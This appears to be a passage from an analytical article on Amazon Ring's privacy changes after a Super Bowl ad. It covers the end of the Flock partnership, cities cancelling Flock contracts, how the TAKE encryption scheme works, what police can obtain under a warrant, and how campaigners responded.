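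The timing does suggest pressure. Ring had been planning the link for almost four months and already had a working one with Axon. Yet four days after the game, when Flock was drawing some of the most hostile posts about Ring, it announced that the Flock version was too much work. Ring also ended its statement by promising to check that future partnerships meet its standards for "customer trust, safety, and privacy", which suggests that a shortage of engineers was not the only problem.

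Ring's explanation could still be true. The review may have found real technical problems that Ring would otherwise have paid to fix, but the partnership was worth less to the company than it had been a week earlier because it was leading customers to return their doorbells.

Ring kept the dog search shown in the ad and gave up Flock, which the ad hadn't shown. This is a difficulty for the pressure theory, but if Ring wanted to calm people down, Flock was the easiest thing to give up because no customer was using it. Siminoff also told Gioino he wasn't sure how much of the social media controversy "translated into like, population". He said this after the cancellation, and a chief executive has good reason to play down a boycott, so the remark is weak evidence of what Ring thought in the week of the game.

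Protest over Flock began well before the ad. Techdirt called the partnership an "unholy matrimony" 12 days after Ring announced it, and Fight for the Future's printable door hanger for owners of Ring cameras apparently dates from October 2025. Ring kept the plan in place despite these objections. If pressure ended the deal, the ad probably contributed by bringing a much larger audience to an objection that campaigners had been making since the autumn. Ring's account would be much more convincing if its review began before 8 February, but neither company gave the start date in its announcement.

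### Cities that ended Flock contracts

In a Fortune article published on 3 March, Gioino counts at least 30 cancelled Flock contracts since the beginning of 2025, 13 months before the game. The headline describes cities as joining Amazon in cutting ties with Flock "following Ring's Super Bowl ad". The ad may have influenced some cities, but Gioino doesn't report how many of the contracts were cancelled after the game.

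The cities' own explanations are mostly about licence-plate readers. Flock told Santa Cruz, California, that its system had broken state law by letting police outside California search the city's data. The city council voted to end the contract, and the city's eight cameras are no longer in use. Becky Daggett, the mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, had high hopes for the technology but cited "community outrage" against it. An official in Windsor, Connecticut, praised the police department's "cooperative relationship" with Flock and called the cameras useful, but didn't mention Ring in the comments Gioino quotes.

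It is unclear whether Boston suspended or ended its contract. A photo caption lists it among the cities that did, but the article reports only that the police department and the Massachusetts ACLU demanded changes to the user agreement. They wanted to restrict data sharing, because Flock's standard terms give the company a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence to disclose an agency's data for investigative purposes.

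Thirty cities are also fewer than 1% of the more than 5,000 in which Flock operates. The ad may have made residents more likely to complain to their councils, though the article has no direct evidence that it did. Conversely, local disputes in 2025 had made Flock familiar to many people, which may be why they seized on Ring's deal so quickly once the ad drew their attention to the company.

### How TAKE works

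Ring's second change concerns video that the owner never shares. EFF's *How Ring Could Really Protect Its Users* (2020) explains that police had to go to owners for security footage kept at home, but can take a warrant for cloud footage to the company, and the owner may never find out. EFF recommended end-to-end encryption, which Ring now offers but has never made the default.

TAKE is a compromise between that option and Ring's old default. Ring describes the process in its white paper:

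1. A newer camera encrypts video before sending it to Ring, using a key that changes every five minutes. Older cameras can't do this, so Ring's servers encrypt their video as soon as it arrives.
2. Ring keeps its copy of the keys in a secure enclave, an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that is designed so that staff can't log in to it.
3. When a feature such as a person alert needs to examine a clip, the enclave releases the key to the server that runs the feature. The server decrypts the clip, analyses it and wipes the key from its memory.
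4. As each key passes 24 hours old, the enclave destroys the secret it would need to produce that key again. It does this with a one-way calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and Ring keeps no backup.
5. The owner's phones, tablets and web browsers keep their own keys. If the owner plays a week-old clip, the app sends Ring the key for that stretch of video so that Ring can prepare it for playback, and Ring then discards the key. Ring can't make the app send one.

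After a day, the owner and any Shared Users (people the owner has given access to a camera) have the keys. The owner can also store recovery keys in an Apple or Google account, and compatible cameras store one by default in case the owner loses a phone. If someone loses every means of recovery, Ring can't restore the old video.

Amazon compares the system to lending a handyman a key "only for as long as the job takes". The comparison fits older video, but for the first 24 hours Ring already has a copy of the key and uses it whenever an active feature needs it, without asking each time.

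The enclave also protects the video less than the keys, because Ring's software examines decrypted clips on servers outside the enclave. Ring discloses this and says it is exploring ways to extend the protection to those servers.

Outsiders can check only part of the design. TAKE uses Messaging Layer Security, a public standard for encrypting material shared by a group of devices, which any expert can inspect, but Ring built the rest itself. Folgner (2026), in *Ring is throwing away its key to your videos*, points out that the white paper contains no independent audit: "Every claim in it is Ring describing Ring." Owners can see a log of devices joining or leaving a camera's group, but according to the white paper it records changes of that kind, not the deletion of keys, so owners have to trust that Ring deletes them.

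If TAKE works as described, it would still be a large improvement on the staff access that led to the FTC case. An employee would be unable to open a recording from last week unless the owner's app supplied the key.

Turning on TAKE does not change the encryption of video already stored, however. A customer who turns it on in December and stores video for 180 days, the longest period Ring offers, could still have recordings that Ring can open until the following June.

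### A warrant after six hours and after three days

Suppose a subscriber's doorbell records a man on the porch, and police think he is a burglar. They could serve Ring with a warrant for the clip six hours later or three days later. The camera's encryption determines what they get.

| Encryption | Warrant after six hours | Warrant after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Old default | Video that police can watch | Video that police can watch |
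| TAKE | Ring still has the key, but says it would provide only an encrypted file | An encrypted file that Ring can't open |
| End-to-end | An encrypted file that Ring could never open | An encrypted file that Ring could never open |

It is unclear whether Ring could give police a TAKE-protected video after six hours. In Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police* (2026), a Ring spokesperson says that with TAKE, the company "will only be able to provide" non-video information and encrypted files. In its guidelines, Ring goes further and says it has access only to videos that neither TAKE nor end-to-end encryption protects. That can't be literally true at midnight on Monday, when Ring's servers could still open the clip to look for a person or a dog. Ring presumably means that it has built no way to open the clip for police.

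A court might order Ring to build one, or to use the keys while it has them. Ring could reply that the enclave releases keys only to approved features and that the company would have to write new software to comply. No court appears to have ruled on this. Fight for the Future rightly warns of a "window where police can request footage", but no one has tested whether police would receive anything they could watch.

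Few warrants are likely to arrive that fast. Officers have to use Amazon's online request system, and Ring warns that verifying a new user's credentials can take at least two business days. Emergency requests are a bigger concern because they are urgent. Ring still reserves the right to respond immediately when someone faces death or serious injury. Its guidelines still refer to disclosing video in such cases, but Ring doesn't explain there whether that includes a TAKE recording less than a day old.

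Police can also ask Ring to preserve material for 90 days, and then for another 90. For a TAKE recording, this would preserve the encrypted file, but Ring describes no way to pause the deletion of the key.

As of Thursday, Ring can hand over the encrypted file, but police need a key from one of the owner's devices to watch it. They can ask the owner for the clip or get a warrant for the owner's phone. This is close to what EFF wanted in 2020, since investigators have to deal with the owner again.

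Ring's new encryption, TAKE, needn't stop a serious investigation. Nancy Guthrie left her phone behind when she disappeared. If she had owned a Ring doorbell with a subscription and TAKE, the key to the video of the intruder would probably have been on that phone, and the FBI would have had to unlock the phone.

### Whether the dog search still works

Ring's white paper doesn't mention Search Party, but its general rules for features suggest that Ring can still scan recent clips for a lost dog. During the first 24 hours, Ring can use its keys for any feature "active" on the customer's account. Search Party is on by default, so it presumably counts as active even for owners who have never heard of it.

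Once Ring has deleted a clip's key, it shouldn't be able to scan the clip by itself. The app sends a key only when the camera's owner does something that requires it, so a neighbour's lost-dog notice shouldn't cause the app to send one. Ring could ask owners to let it search their older video, but it doesn't appear to have announced any plan to do so.

The limit will seldom matter to a dog's owner, because most people report a missing dog soon after it escapes. When they post a notice the same day, every useful clip is less than a day old. But if a family waits until Thursday to report a dog that ran off on Monday, Ring can no longer search Monday's clips, which might have shown which way the dog went.

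Ring might also be able to get around the limit. While it has the key, its software could record that a clip contains a small brown dog, and Ring could search those records later without opening the video. The white paper has rules for keys and decrypted video but doesn't specify how long Ring keeps the information its software extracts from a clip. The same problem would be more serious if the software recorded people's clothing.

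TAKE therefore does little about the main complaint against the ad, that software could search a whole neighbourhood's cameras at once. It shortens the period a search can cover to about a day. That would meaningfully limit anyone trying to trace a person's movements over the past month, but would barely affect a search for someone who walked by an hour ago.

### How far the rollout has got

Amazon's August announcement gave no date for finishing the rollout, as PPC Land's *Ring drops its copy of video keys as TAKE becomes default* (2026) noted. As of December 2026, Ring doesn't appear to have announced that the rollout is complete or said how many customers have TAKE.

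Some coverage made the change sound more immediate than it was. TechSpot wrote that TAKE was "rolling out as the default for users worldwide", but a customer's cameras stay on their current setting until Ring invites that customer to enrol. Many owners may therefore still have the old default, which lets Ring open their recordings for as long as it stores them.

Ring turned on Search Party by default, but existing customers have to wait for an invitation to get the stronger encryption, TAKE. The difference is partly technical. TAKE's keys have to come from the customer's own app, so Ring can't turn it on entirely from its servers as it could with Search Party.

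### What campaigners made of TAKE

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) responded for EFF on 11 September in *Cold TAKE*. They accept that TAKE is meant to reduce the amount of video available to Ring, and so potentially to police. But they write that it "might technically add a speed bump" to getting at full video and falls well short of the privacy people should demand from doorbell cameras.

"Speed bump" is a fair description of the first 24 hours, when Ring's servers can still open a clip and only the system's design and Ring's policy keep the police from getting it, but it is too harsh for older recordings. If Ring really has destroyed its only copy of a key, an investigator who asks the company for last month's video will never be able to watch it without the owner's key.

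EFF was comparing TAKE with what it had asked for in "Encrypt It Already", a campaign it launched in January 2026, before the ad. The campaign urged Ring, Apple, Google and others to expand end-to-end encryption and make it the default where it already exists. TAKE falls short of that standard, though it is a clear improvement on Ring's old default.

Fight for the Future called TAKE "a big security improvement" that would significantly limit access by Ring's employees and by police, and credited years of campaigning against Ring. It also warned that even after the rollout, hackers could get recent videos and employees would have access to recordings. Ring says it designed the enclave to keep its staff out, which somewhat weakens the warning about employees. But clips are decrypted on servers outside the enclave, and without an audit nobody outside the company can confirm how well Ring protects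 them.

Both groups want Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default, and in the meantime Fight for the Future urges owners to turn it on themselves. End-to-end encryption would go much further than TAKE, but it would also disable much of what Ring sells. Besides AI video search, owners lose written descriptions of clips and access for Shared Users, according to TechRepublic's *Ring's New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* (2026). Ring's tool for proving that a clip is unaltered also doesn't work with it, which could matter to anyone who wants to use a clip as evidence.

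Ring has made the choice somewhat easier. According to its help page, owners who use the older version of end-to-end encryption give up many features, including round-the-clock recording, which the new version keeps. Owners can also now choose the encryption for each camera, so a family could use end-to-end encryption in the living room and TAKE at the front door. But the older cameras that rely on Ring's servers to encrypt their video can't use end-to-end encryption, so their owners would have to buy new ones to get it.

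The disagreement over the default is mostly about what a doorbell camera is for. If it is for recording the porch in case something happens, the owner loses little with end-to-end encryption. But Ring's business increasingly depends on software that analyzes the video, and the company is unlikely to switch that off for everyone by making encryption the default unless a law or a large loss of customers forces it to.

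### What stayed the same

Ring kept the three features that its critics most wanted it to change. Search Party is still on by default. According to Ring's white paper, TAKE does not cover anything a customer shares through Neighbors, so a clip of a dog shared there loses that encryption, including any part that shows a neighbour walking past.

Familiar Faces is still available, and Ring doesn't discuss the feature's face profiles in the white paper. Ring keeps an unnamed face for at least 30 days but keeps its copy of the video keys for only one day. It might therefore still have a record of a visitor's face weeks after losing the ability to open the video it came from. In its police guidelines, Ring lists videos and recorded customer service calls as examples of content that police need a warrant to obtain, but doesn't mention face profiles.

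Community Requests also continue, and Ring called them "a core feature" in the statement that ended the Flock deal. Owners can still answer a request with an old recording under TAKE, because the app supplies the key when they decide to share. As more cameras move to TAKE, police who want video more than a day old will have more reason to ask owners instead of Ring, so they may well send more of these requests.
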